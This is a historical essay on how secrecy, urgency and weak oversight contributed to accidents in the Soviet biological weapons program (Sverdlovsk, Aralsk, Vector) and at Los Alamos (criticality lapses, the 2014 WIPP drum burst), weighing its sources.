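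People also disagreed about what the laboratory was for. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. An amount that small could have come from a research experiment, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research. American intelligence analysts thought the release was thousands of times larger and took that as evidence of a weapons plant. Wade (1994, *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*) asked in the New York Times why the Soviet Union would have gone to such lengths to lie about a mere research accident. Alibek says the site was producing anthrax weapons for the Soviet arsenal. He is a better witness on this than on the filter, because he later helped run the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that took over the work.

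### What secrecy cost

According to Scientific American, the leader of the night crew told the commander of Compound 19 what had happened, and the commander told the Ministry of Defense, which ordered him to keep quiet. Meselson suspects that the people at Compound 19 lied to Moscow at first, since the commander had good reason to. In both accounts, nobody told the city's doctors.

Inhalation anthrax is rare, and doctors who had never seen a case would have needed some time to recognize it. But a telephone call on April 3 would have told them what to expect. Antibiotics work well against anthrax if people take them before symptoms appear, and nobody had symptoms yet. Meselson and colleagues estimate that about 7,000 people lived in the most exposed part of the city outside the military compounds and the ceramics factory. The health service vaccinated several times that many people later in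 the month, so it could probably have reached them with antibiotics. This might have saved most of the people who died, though it is impossible to know how many.

The false story may also have led to deaths after the doctors had their diagnosis. At least 27 of the people who died did not fall ill until April 12 or later. The spores had spread through the air, so the people at greatest risk were those who had been downwind on April 2, including patients' coworkers who lived across town. But medical teams were giving antibiotics to patients' households, which would have made sense if families had shared contaminated meat. The vaccination campaign probably helped some of the people who had been downwind, but only by luck, because it covered the right district.

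Alibek goes further and argues that the cover-up turned a medical emergency into an epidemic, because washing roofs and trees stirred the spores up again. Meselson and colleagues are more convincing. They thought the washing caused few if any of the inhalation cases, and the number of new fatal cases fell steadily from week to week, as one would expect after a single release.

Secrecy also kept information from other parts of the Soviet state. Alibek heard from a military official that Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, went to Compound 19 and demanded to be let in, but that the guards turned him away on the defense minister's orders. Years later, Soviet diplomats had to report the laboratory's location to the United Nations, but the defense ministry would not give them the coordinates. One diplomat asked Meselson, who had gotten the coordinates from the CIA and passed them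 on.

Other weapons plants needed to know what had gone wrong so they could avoid repeating it. Alibek says that nobody told them officially, but that within a year every senior official in his organization had heard about the accident through gossip. He pieced the story together and applied some of its lessons at the plants he ran. Because of the secrecy, though, managers were learning from a story that was wrong in places. After the Baikonur explosion, a commission had written a frank report for the people who ran the missile program. If anyone wrote a similar report on Sverdlovsk, it has never been made public.

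### Why outside experts believed the story

In 1988 Meselson called the Soviet explanation "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and Wampler and Blanton report that he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. Those statements were firmer than the position he now describes. He now says he had no strong belief either way and should have made clear that he was only passing on what the Russians had told him.

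Meselson had reasons to doubt a leak. Textbooks said that anthrax appears within about a week of infection, but people in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill for six weeks. That fit bad meat, which can sit in a refrigerator, better than a cloud that passes in hours. An American physicist who was living in the city that April noticed nothing unusual. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson had helped show that the samples were bee droppings. The location also seemed to count against a leak. Alibek quotes Raymond Zilinskas, who later co-wrote the standard history of the Soviet program, as writing in 1980 that no nation would be stupid enough to put a biological warfare facility near a major city.

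American intelligence analysts were right about the leak, but they too had trouble explaining why cases continued for six weeks, and they assumed that the later victims had eaten contaminated meat. They also believed that the Soviet army had handled the outbreak almost alone, when it had taken little or no part in the public health work. Monkey studies from the 1950s had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease, which explained the later cases. Both sides had overlooked this published research, so Soviet secrecy was only partly to blame for the confusion. Secrecy did keep everyone from seeing the autopsies and the victims' addresses, which settled the question quickly once the team had them.

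Alibek told PBS Frontline that if the United States had pressed as hard in 1979 as it did in 1990, the Soviet program would have been gone by the mid-1980s. That seems doubtful, because the Reagan administration made the accusation loudly for years, despite a few scientists' doubts, and the program continued. But the United States never filed a formal complaint under the treaty, and proof would have made it harder to avoid filing one.

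### Yeltsin's admission and the later denials

In February 1992 Yeltsin privately told President George H. W. Bush that an accident at a military biological facility had caused the outbreak. That May he said publicly, without giving details, that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause." An April 1992 law promised the victims' families bigger pensions, but Wampler and Blanton wrote in 2001 that the families had apparently never received them.

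The Russian military did not accept Yeltsin's account. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior defense ministry official who had worked at Compound 19 in the 1980s, told an interviewer that the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He said he had compared three explanations by computer and that sabotage intended to discredit the laboratory had scored highest. He also claimed that nobody on the base had fallen ill, though the government's list of the dead includes five people who lived there. He said an outbreak from a single release would have ended in two or three days, but the monkey studies had shown otherwise.

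His best argument was that scientists had found four different strains of anthrax in the victims, which seemed to rule out a single source. Early tests on preserved tissue from 11 victims had suggested three or four variants. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) found evidence of one dominant strain, from a group common in Europe and Asia. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) sequenced the bacterium's genome from the tissue of two victims and found no mixture of strains and no sign of genetic engineering. The other samples contained too little DNA for the same analysis, so a mixture is still possible.

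Even a mixture of strains would not clear the army, since a laboratory that keeps several strains could release more than one. The genome does not prove that the army was responsible either, because bad meat could also have carried a natural strain. The genetic work does count against a later claim by Pyotr Burgasov, the former deputy health minister who had presented the meat story in the United States. According to The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec*, he claimed that the Sverdlovsk strains occur only in Canada or South Africa, but the wild relatives that Sahl and colleagues found were mostly from Eastern Europe.

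Since Vladimir Putin came to power, the Russian government has gone further than Yevstigneyev by denying that the Soviet Union or Russia ever had an offensive biological weapons program. Russia had still never let a foreigner inside Compound 19 when Scientific American published its account, almost four decades after the leak.

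## Biopreparat, the weapons program under a civilian name

The laboratory that leaked anthrax in 1979 belonged to the army. Most of what outsiders know about Soviet biological weapons comes from people who worked in a different part of the program, Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian agency that made drugs and vaccines. From the 1970s until the early 1990s, its institutes developed biological weapons for the Ministry of Defense, although the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning them. Biopreparat's origins don't support calling it an example of military drift, even though a civilian agency doing military work looks like one.

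### How Ovchinnikov won military backing

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s most of its top officers thought nuclear weapons had made them unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked for Biopreparat, recalled that the military command considered ending the program because it produced so little. Soviet biology was also weak. Until 1964, Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the state had forbidden biologists to teach anything but his theories. When American researchers began to develop genetic engineering in the early 1970s, few Soviet microbiologists understood it.

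Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov used the military to rescue Soviet biology. Ovchinnikov joined the Communist Party at 28, and by the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the committee of Party leaders that ran the country. He apparently concluded that the leaders would fund biology to catch up with the West only if it promised them weapons. He reportedly said that the Party would give nothing for ten new drugs but full support for one weapon, though Zilinskas notes that the story may be apocryphal. Several former weapons scientists said that he had no personal interest in weapons but wanted political influence and research money to hand out.

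Ovchinnikov's ally was General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had run the weapons program since the 1950s and had to defend it against skeptical colleagues. Smirnov could now cite genetic engineering as a reason to support the program, particularly if the Americans might be using it too. In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Party's Central Committee a memorandum proposing a long and expensive state effort like the one that had built the Soviet atomic bomb. A secret decree in 1971 gave high priority to biotechnology for military use and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A public decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

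This account is plausible, but the evidence for parts of it is thin. The only source for the memorandum is Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain. He had never read it and was repeating what friends at the Academy of Sciences had told him. Zilinskas infers much of Ovchinnikov's influence over the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, from the posts and prizes Ovchinnikov received. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute confirmed in an interview that Ovchinnikov had persuaded the leadership, but said he had argued for "biosecurity." The dates are also uncertain. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that the Politburo formed and funded Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974, so the agency may have existed only on paper for its first couple of years.

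### Drift or cover?

Biopreparat was a military program with a civilian cover from the start, rather than a civilian one that drifted into weapons work. The military decree came three years before the civilian one. The agency answered to the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defense, and a general ran it. Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Biopreparat could pass as part of the Soviet Union's large existing industry for making drugs and dietary supplements by fermentation.

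The Soviet anti-plague system, a public health service that protected the country from plague and other dangerous diseases, is a better example of drift. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, writes that the service took the lead in defending the country against biological attack during the 1960s, a reasonable job for it. By the mid-1970s it was also carrying out tasks for the offensive program. Its researchers had orders to pass on findings that might interest the military, but most of its institute directors, and perhaps all of them, knew little or nothing about the offensive program, so they could hardly have resisted the change in the service's purpose.

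Ovchinnikov's career is harder to classify. If he really cared only about the science, he accepted the weapons work to get it funded, and the 1974 decree did bring money to ordinary laboratories. That would also be a kind of drift, started by the scientists.

### Staff, clearances and cover stories

Biopreparat was headquartered in a Moscow mansion that had once belonged to the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff. Its main institutes were in Leningrad, in two towns near Moscow, at Koltsovo in Siberia and at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. A government commission that coordinated arms production set its plans. Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, recalls that the last five-year plan included nearly 300 projects. The staff called the Ministry of Defense "the Customer." The ministry also kept its own laboratories, and the ministries of health and agriculture ran other parts of the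 program.

Estimates of its size are rough. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole program. That is fewer than Davis gives for Biopreparat alone, perhaps because Davis includes workshops and garages. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height and the Ministry of Defense's laboratories another 15,000. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Tucker and Zilinskas 2002) puts the whole program's workforce at about 60,000. The totals are close, but these writers may have relied on some of the same former staff, so their estimates may not be independent.

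The biological program was more highly classified than nuclear weapons because it was illegal. People needed a special "F clearance" to know about it. Officers posed as civilians. Alibek, a colonel, never wore his uniform and carried two internal passports, one identifying him as a civilian employee. Every secret activity had a "legend," a cover story that gave it a peaceful or defensive purpose. If a local official asked what an institute was doing, the staff would say it worked on defense against disease and that this was why the work was secret. According to Zilinskas, most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know what their work was ultimately for.

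The KGB gave a justification to the scientists who did know about the weapons program. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had been required to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States had a secret offensive program, so the Soviet Union needed one too. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Some of the scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism, but they could not check the KGB's claim. Zilinskas believes that top intelligence officials had the information but did not necessarily pass it on.

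For a while, American agencies spread the same falsehood. Leitenberg reports that the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a covert American program had continued after 1969. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not influenced the decision to expand the Soviet program, but it must have made the KGB's story a little more believable.

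Compartmentalization also kept senior officials from asking questions. Brezhnev's Politburo left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defense, and once Brezhnev was known to favor a plan, the officials below him carried it out. Even within the General Staff, probably only a few people knew that an expansion was being considered. The secrecy was still effective twenty years later. American researchers interviewed high-level Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993, and the resulting two volumes do not contain the word "biological." Officials normally learned that the program existed only if they were going to work on it, which made independent oversight of its cost, legality or safety nearly impossible.

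### Berlin's infection and the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk

The first known deaths from the program's research came long before Biopreparat. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the army's biological institute outside Moscow, caught plague without realizing it while working on a new vaccine. He went to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two people there. All three died. The city's health authorities acted quickly and stopped the disease from spreading. The Kremlin decided that the institute was a danger to the capital and moved it to Gorodomlya Island, in a lake about 350 kilometers to the northwest.

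An island was safer for the neighbors, but a scientist visiting Moscow from an island could still have carried the plague there, as Berlin had. The institute also lost the protection of an island during the Second World War, when it moved twice more to escape the Germans and ended up in an old hospital in the city of Kirov. After the war it opened the Sverdlovsk branch.

The army tested biological weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. In August 1971 a young fisheries researcher returned from a voyage around the sea to her home in Aralsk, a port on the northern shore, and passed smallpox to her younger brother. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease in 1936, and its last imported outbreak had been ten years before this one. Ten people caught it, and three of them died, an adult and two babies, all unvaccinated. Officials ended the outbreak by imposing a quarantine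 and vaccinating about 49,000 people in a little over two weeks. They kept it secret and did not report it to the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required them to.

These figures come from the Soviet health officials' report, which a Kazakh scientist gave to American researchers in 2001. Zilinskas helped edit the report's translation, but in 2016 he dated the outbreak to 1972 and wrote that the first patient infected 11 other people, five of whom died. The report is the better source for the numbers because the officials who fought the outbreak wrote it at the time. It is less trustworthy on the cause, because those officials could not have mentioned weapons tests even if they knew about them.

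The report suggested that the researcher had caught smallpox in one of the port towns, possibly from a strain that had come from Afghanistan. In 2002 she told Alan Zelicoff, an American physician at Sandia National Laboratories, that she had never left the ship. Zelicoff concluded that the virus had drifted over from a weapons test as the ship passed the island. In a 2001 newspaper interview, Pyotr Burgasov, the former health official who had promoted the tainted meat story about Sverdlovsk, had also blamed a test. But Burgasov was a poor witness who wrongly said that all the victims had died.

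Other experts disagreed about Zelicoff's conclusion in commentaries published with Tucker and Zilinskas's edition of the report. Sergei Popov, who had spent 16 years at Biopreparat, was not surprised by it and said the military had tested smallpox on the island in the early 1970s. Jack Woodall, an infectious disease specialist, thought there was too little evidence to tell whether the outbreak began with a weapons test or in a port. He pointed out that smallpox was spreading from Afghanistan at the time and that Soviet officials routinely hid ordinary epidemics too. He also doubted that the virus could have survived about 15 kilometers in the air. D. A. Henderson, who had led the global smallpox eradication campaign, thought a test was possible but rejected Zelicoff's suggestion that the strain was unusually virulent or resistant to the vaccine.

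A test is probably the best explanation for the Aralsk outbreak, but the case for it is much weaker than the case against Compound 19. Dozens of patients at Sverdlovsk had been downwind of the compound on one particular day, whereas the argument for a test depends on where one woman was during a few days in July, and her memory contradicts the written record. Woodall suggested looking for the ship's log and the wind records from Aralsk airport, which might settle the matter.

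If a test caused the outbreak, the Ministry of Defense was responsible, since Biopreparat was not yet operating. Distance would then have failed as a safeguard because a ship came too close. Burgasov said the ship had entered a 40-kilometer exclusion zone. It is unclear whether the people on board knew about any such zone, and secrecy would have prevented anyone from telling them why it mattered. The outbreak seems to have changed little on the island. The military kept using it until 1992, and in the late 1980s up to 800 scientists and soldiers worked there during the testing season.

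### Stepnogorsk and Ustinov's death

After the leak at the army's Sverdlovsk laboratory, the authorities closed the production plant there and moved its work to Biopreparat's site at Stepnogorsk. As in 1937, they responded to an accident by moving the work farther from a big Russian city. The move also put more weapons work under civilian cover.

Biopreparat's best-known accident happened at Vector, its virus institute at Koltsovo. In April 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a senior scientist, pricked his thumb with a syringe containing Marburg virus, which causes severe bleeding and is often fatal. He died on April 30. The emergency plan worked well. A medical team met him as he left the laboratory and took him to an isolation hospital on the grounds. Nobody outside the program caught the disease. Alibek says a pathologist who took part in the autopsy also pricked himself and died some weeks later.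 Tucker and Zilinskas do not mention the pathologist, but they report another infection with the same strain in 1990, which the victim survived.

Investigators from the Ministry of Health and the KGB decided that Ustinov was mainly to blame because he had not followed the safety rules. Alibek says that Ustinov had ignored some of them, but also that Vector's director had complained constantly about the "inhuman pace" of the work. People who work long hours in heavy protective suits get tired and careless. Managers had also let the Marburg research begin before Vector had a supply of antiserum, so doctors had to wait for it to arrive from Moscow. The antiserum did not help Ustinov, and might not have even if Vector had stocked it from the start. None of his colleagues was allowed to stop working while he was dying.

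This is an example of mission urgency, and Alibek is a fairly good witness to it because he was one of the managers who applied the pressure. Blaming Ustinov also fits Sagan's prediction about scapegoats, since the alternative to blaming him was to slow the work down.

The rules prohibited circulating reports about accidents. Headquarters sent all its facilities urgent orders to improve their containment and report back within ten days without telling them why, as it had after Sverdlovsk. The story spread by word of mouth anyway. A director who received such an order might well have bought better equipment, but the trouble at Vector was overwork and shortcuts, and the order gave other directors no reason to look for those. The program then replaced its existing Marburg strain with the virus from Ustinov's body and named it "Variant U." Harmon (2002), in *Germs*, remarks that this was consistent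 with his colleagues' careers.

In late 1989 Biopreparat wanted to test the new weapon. Vector's test chambers were not ready, and managers ruled out another site as too close to Moscow, so Alibek chose Stepnogorsk. Its director, Gennady Lepyoshkin, protested that the plant had never tested viruses and that the work was "just too dangerous." Alibek told him not to argue. The test went ahead, apparently without an accident. Unlike the officers who let the crowd stay on the pad at Baikonur, Lepyoshkin objected, but he had nobody to appeal to except the man who wanted the test.

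The number of other accidents is unknown. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a survey published in 2022, counts the Sverdlovsk leak as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons program since the treaty took effect, and considers several others nearly certain. The handful of known accidents among some 60,000 people is not much evidence that the program was careful, because it banned accident reports even among its own staff.

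### What the witnesses could know

Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Ministry of Defense had yet spoken truthfully about the program. Under Russian law, people can be imprisoned for revealing secrets from before 1992. The archives are also closed, so the history relies on the accounts of former Biopreparat staff, who knew their own institutes well. But even the managers lacked the clearance to know why the leadership had made its decisions or how the army planned to use the weapons, and on those subjects they mostly repeated what military colleagues had told them. The Federation of American Scientists lists the program's purpose and intended targets among the questions that remain open.

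Defectors also have a reason to exaggerate, since their new hosts value them for what they know. Alibek writes that in 1988 he met three colonels to plan how to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with disease agents. Davis says that missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. His finding conflicts with Davis's claim but not with Alibek's, because Alibek and the colonels could have planned a weapon that was never built.

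There is much better evidence that the program existed, was very large and broke the treaty. Several defectors said so independently, Politburo documents support them, and a Russian president admitted it. The evidence for the accident stories is between the two in strength. Ustinov's death is not in doubt, but most of the details about overwork and what headquarters did afterwards come from Alibek.

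### Exposure and official end

Western governments could have looked harder. Davis complains that after 1972 they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets because they believed that only nuclear weapons mattered. Britain's original draft of the treaty had provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them.

In October 1989 Pasechnik traveled to France to visit a maker of pharmaceutical equipment, and asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. Alibek had approved the trip. Pasechnik was the first person to defect from Biopreparat in its fifteen years, and the British debriefed him for years before the public learned his name in 1994.

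In March 1990 the United States and Britain formally asked the Soviet government to end the program. Over the next sixteen months their leaders and senior officials raised it as many as fifteen times. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that the program existed. Politburo documents show that he knew about it, although Leitenberg adds that military officials habitually lied to him as well. The Politburo had discussed the program since November 1986 and had considered destroying the weapons stockpiles while keeping everything else. According to Zilinskas, Gorbachev approved a gradual reduction in 1987. An American and British team made its first visit to Biopreparat sites in secret in January 1991, and Alibek's defection the next year convinced both governments that the offensive work was continuing.

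Under American pressure, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and that the program had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials who had run it, but Leitenberg says he did neither. That September, Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military biological laboratories, but negotiations over how to do this broke down in 1996.

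American and European aid paid for many of Biopreparat's own institutes to switch to civilian work, and foreign visitors could check what the institutes were doing. The agency had pretended to be civilian for two decades, and now it largely was. But the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

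## Nuclear safety lapses at Los Alamos

Unlike Biopreparat, Los Alamos National Laboratory has always had reports on its safety problems. Between 2005 and 2016, government reviewers, outside experts and the laboratory's own employees criticized its handling of a single hazard more than 40 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017). The lapses continued anyway, so Los Alamos is a good case for testing how much secrecy contributes to poor safety.

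The hazard is a criticality accident, an unintended nuclear chain reaction that can start when too much plutonium or enriched uranium is in one place. It produces a blue flash and a burst of radiation that can kill anyone close by, usually without an explosion. The Center, an investigative news organization, counted at least 60 such accidents worldwide, which killed 21 people, including three Los Alamos workers.

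### Daghlian and Slotin

In 1945 Los Alamos scientists were measuring by hand how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction. On August 21, Harry Daghlian was doing this with only a security guard nearby when he dropped a heavy brick onto the assembly. He died in September.

The laboratory already knew how to protect people from such bursts. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, describes two other experiments, in July 1945, that released far more radiation than planned. The experimenters were behind a concrete wall and received only small doses. The only new procedure that Malenfant mentions after Daghlian's accident, though, is a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone.

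On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was in the laboratory with seven other people when a colleague named Graves, who was going to run some experiments while Slotin was away, asked him for a demonstration. Slotin said he didn't have the right materials, then remembered that some plutonium cores had arrived that morning and offered to do it "in about two minutes." Another scientist, R. E. Schreiber, joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. As Slotin was lowering a metal shell over a core, the shell slipped and started a nuclear reaction. He stopped the reaction by flipping the shell off at once, but died nine days later at the age of 35.

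Schreiber wrote a report while Slotin was dying. He did not think Slotin had been negligent, because Slotin had nominally followed the rules. He thought everyone in the room who understood the experiment was equally responsible, since any of them could have objected and nobody had. He doubted new rules would prevent another accident. He wanted several people to have a veto over each plan, and observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also wanted the laboratory to transfer anyone who "ceases to be nervous about the work."

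Malenfant is harsher, noting that Slotin did the experiment on the spur of the moment, without a plan, in a cluttered room, and that management had been negligent after each of the earlier accidents. There is some doubt about how reckless Slotin was. Schreiber believed that Slotin had put in wedges to catch the shell and that they had failed, while the Center for Public Integrity says he was holding the two halves apart with a screwdriver. Either way, Slotin's colleagues trusted him because he had done this safely before, an example of what Vaughan decades later named normalization of deviance.

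Urgency is a weaker explanation. Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* reprints a history in which the physicist Hugh Paxton attributes the hand experiments to "wartime urgency." They probably did begin that way, but Japan had announced its surrender about a week before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came nine months into peacetime. The laboratory still had a schedule, since Schreiber was at the site to check parts for bomb tests that summer, but nobody needed Slotin's demonstration that afternoon.

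After Slotin's accident, the deputy director stopped all such work by hand until the laboratory had built a place to do it by remote control. This protected people much better than a rule would have, because it worked even when they were careless. But it covered only experiments. In 1958 the chemist Cecil Kelley was alone, mixing plutonium residue in a tank, when the plutonium became too concentrated. He died about 35 hours later.

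### The photograph and the shutdown

Los Alamos now handles plutonium in a building called PF-4, which opened in the late 1970s. When the Center published its investigation in 2017, PF-4 was the only place in the United States that could make plutonium cores for nuclear weapons.

On August 11, 2011, technicians at Los Alamos set eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, hoping to please their bosses. They worked in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. The technician handling the rods did not have permission to use it, and he put in about 25 percent more material than its posted limit.

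A supervisor came back from lunch, saw the rods and told a technician to move them apart, which broke the rules. Hands and bodies reflect neutrons back into the plutonium, so reaching in could have started a chain reaction. She should have cleared the room and called the criticality specialists. A more senior official then let the other people in the room keep working. About 90 minutes passed before anyone telephoned Doug Bowen, the laboratory's top criticality expert.

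No chain reaction occurred, and it is hard to say how near one was, because posted limits normally include a safety margin. The Center says that a few more rods would have been enough to cause a disaster. Bowen argued that people who had already ignored so many controls could easily have brought in more rods for the picture.

The laboratory had been warned for years that its protections against accidental nuclear chain reactions, known as criticality accidents, were inadequate. In 2005 its criticality safety program failed to meet many industry standards. The next year the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that reviews safety at nuclear weapons sites, concluded that the laboratory had ten criticality engineers and needed more than three times as many. A senior manager replied that the laboratory did not believe a criticality accident was "credible," although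 three of its employees had died in such accidents.

In September 2007, Board members found much more nuclear material in PF-4's vaults than the inventories showed. The laboratory closed the building for a month and said it had set up a committee to fix the problems. When the Department of Energy checked in 2010, it found no record that the committee had ever met. The laboratory had promised to meet the standards in 2007, but it postponed the date to 2008, then 2010, then 2011.

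After the photograph, Bowen says, 12 of the 14 people on the criticality safety staff left within about a year and a half. He blames their managers. He says an official from one of the companies running the laboratory repeatedly told him the laboratory didn't need a criticality safety program. Bowen was a party to the dispute, and the official did not answer the Center's requests for comment. But a group of government experts who looked into the departures in April 2012 also reported that the staff "had lost trust in their line management."

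The Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog, cites Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board figures showing 16 criticality violations at the laboratory in 2011, 15 in 2012, and another 15 in the first six months of 2013. The increase probably doesn't mean that staff were reporting more of their mistakes, since most of those best able to spot a violation had left. The Board's staff visited in May 2013 and found serious violations of Department of Energy rules and industry standards. In a letter to the energy secretary, the Board (2013) added that some of the problems were so old that they also pointed to flaws in federal oversight.

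Managers first stopped work in one room, where the Board's staff had found improperly stored nuclear material. Then, on June 27, 2013, the laboratory's director halted programmatic work throughout PF-4, according to *TA-55 Conduct of Operations and Criticality Safety Programmatic Pause* (2013), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons program.

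Parts of the building stayed shut for nearly four years, though the director and his overseers had expected a short stop. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing*, the shutdown halted two kinds of work that the United States did nowhere else: taking apart old cores to check that the rest of the arsenal still worked, and making new ones. The laboratory had estimated in 2013 that a shutdown would cost as much as $1.36 million a day in lost productivity.

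The restart also went badly. The Department of Energy's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016) was one of several attempts to check whether the fixes had worked. In late 2016 the laboratory destroyed a core in an attempted test and learned nothing useful from it. That year it violated criticality rules three times as often as the department's other 23 nuclear sites combined, and it was the only site that the department graded as not meeting expectations. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) complained that the laboratory's improvement plan still contained no firm milestones. Managers reset the goals each year because they did not know how many specialists they would have, although their 2013 plan had called for at least 25.

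In 2011, the pressure to produce at Los Alamos hurt nobody, but the program lost years of production as a result. The interruption was longer than at Baikonur, where the rush to launch killed people but the missile flew about three months later.

### The drum that closed a repository

While PF-4 was shut, a mistake in another part of the laboratory closed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The plant is a deep repository in a salt bed where the government buries plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work. On February 14, 2014, a drum burst there and released radioactive material, some of which reached the surface.

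A technical team from the Department of Energy (2015) traced the release to Drum 68660, which Los Alamos had packed. Its contents were chemically incompatible and reacted until the drum broke open. The team considered outside causes, including reduced ventilation after an earlier fire at the repository, but KSL reported that the evidence indicated a reaction inside the drum. Workers at Los Alamos had soaked up liquid in the waste with a wheat-based cat litter. They should have used a mineral litter, but the written procedure specified the wrong absorbent, and none of its reviewers caught the error.

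The burst contaminated 21 people with low levels of radioactivity, and the repository's managers were partly to blame for the contamination. Investigators found that the ventilation system was badly designed and did not work properly, and that safety programs and safety culture at the site had deteriorated (Department of Energy, 2016). As a result, radioactive material escaped, and the staff were slow to recognize what had happened and responded poorly.

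The repository did not resume burying waste until January 2017. The department first estimated that recovery would cost about $240 million, not counting a new ventilation system. It also agreed to pay for about $74 million of projects in New Mexico to settle the state's penalties. The government has no other repository of this kind, so waste backed up at weapons sites around the country. A wrong word in a Los Alamos procedure had stopped shipments from all of these sites, which is the sort of tight coupling that worried Perrow.

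After a wildfire burned close to Los Alamos in 2011, the laboratory promised the state that it would remove thousands of cubic meters of waste by the end of June 2014. It was therefore in a hurry, but not for a military reason. The deadline may have made people less careful, though the same mistake could have happened without one. Secrecy is an even weaker explanation. The technical team had trouble reconstructing how Los Alamos had treated the waste because the laboratory's records were incomplete and inconsistent.

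### Who can stop the work

The University of California ran Los Alamos for the government from the beginning until 2006, when a consortium of the university and three private companies took over. NNSA supervised the consortium and paid it a fee. The Department of Energy also offered it millions of dollars in bonuses for meeting deadlines for weapons designs and components, and a bonus for meeting basic criticality safety standards. Bowen thought the safety bonus was a bad idea, because a contractor should not get extra money for doing the minimum.

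Penalties were weak. In August 2015 NNSA threatened to fine the consortium a little over half a million dollars for its criticality problems, less than the laboratory's estimate of the cost of one day of shutdown. NNSA's head then decided not to impose the fine. The Energy Department could also give the contract to someone else, which was a stronger sanction. In 2016 it decided not to extend the consortium's contract, and Ernest Moniz, then energy secretary, said the safety lapses had played a part. A new consortium took over in 2018.

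The laboratory was already failing to meet criticality standards in 2005, when the university ran it alone, so profit did not create the problem. Critics of the companies have a good case that the bonuses made managers care more about output than safety, but it is not clear that a government agency employing the same people directly would have done better.

The laboratory's director and the Department of Energy can both stop work, but they also want the laboratory's output. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no stake in the output, but it has no regulatory authority and cannot shut anything down. According to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*, the department does not have to follow the Board's recommendations, only respond to them publicly. The Board's independent oversight therefore depends on its ability to publish.

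This arrangement did help in 2013, when the Board's staff found the violations that led managers to close the first room. But the Board had warned in 2006 about the shortage of specialists. A regulator with the power to close PF-4 might have closed it years earlier, before the photograph was taken.

### Was secrecy to blame?

Managers at Los Alamos, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board all knew about the laboratory's criticality problems, and the public could have known a good deal. At a congressional hearing in 2007, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman accused the laboratory of "arrogance."

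Secrecy did matter on the day of the photograph. The laboratory made no announcement, and the Center published the pictures only in 2017. Bowen says senior managers put off calling in the specialists because they didn't want the story in the newspapers. If he is right, their fear of publicity kept people in a room with the rods longer than necessary. But those managers were hiding an embarrassment, not a military secret, and they feared the newspapers only because America has a free press. Sagan's prediction that organizations protect their reputations fits this case better than the idea that classification hides hazards.

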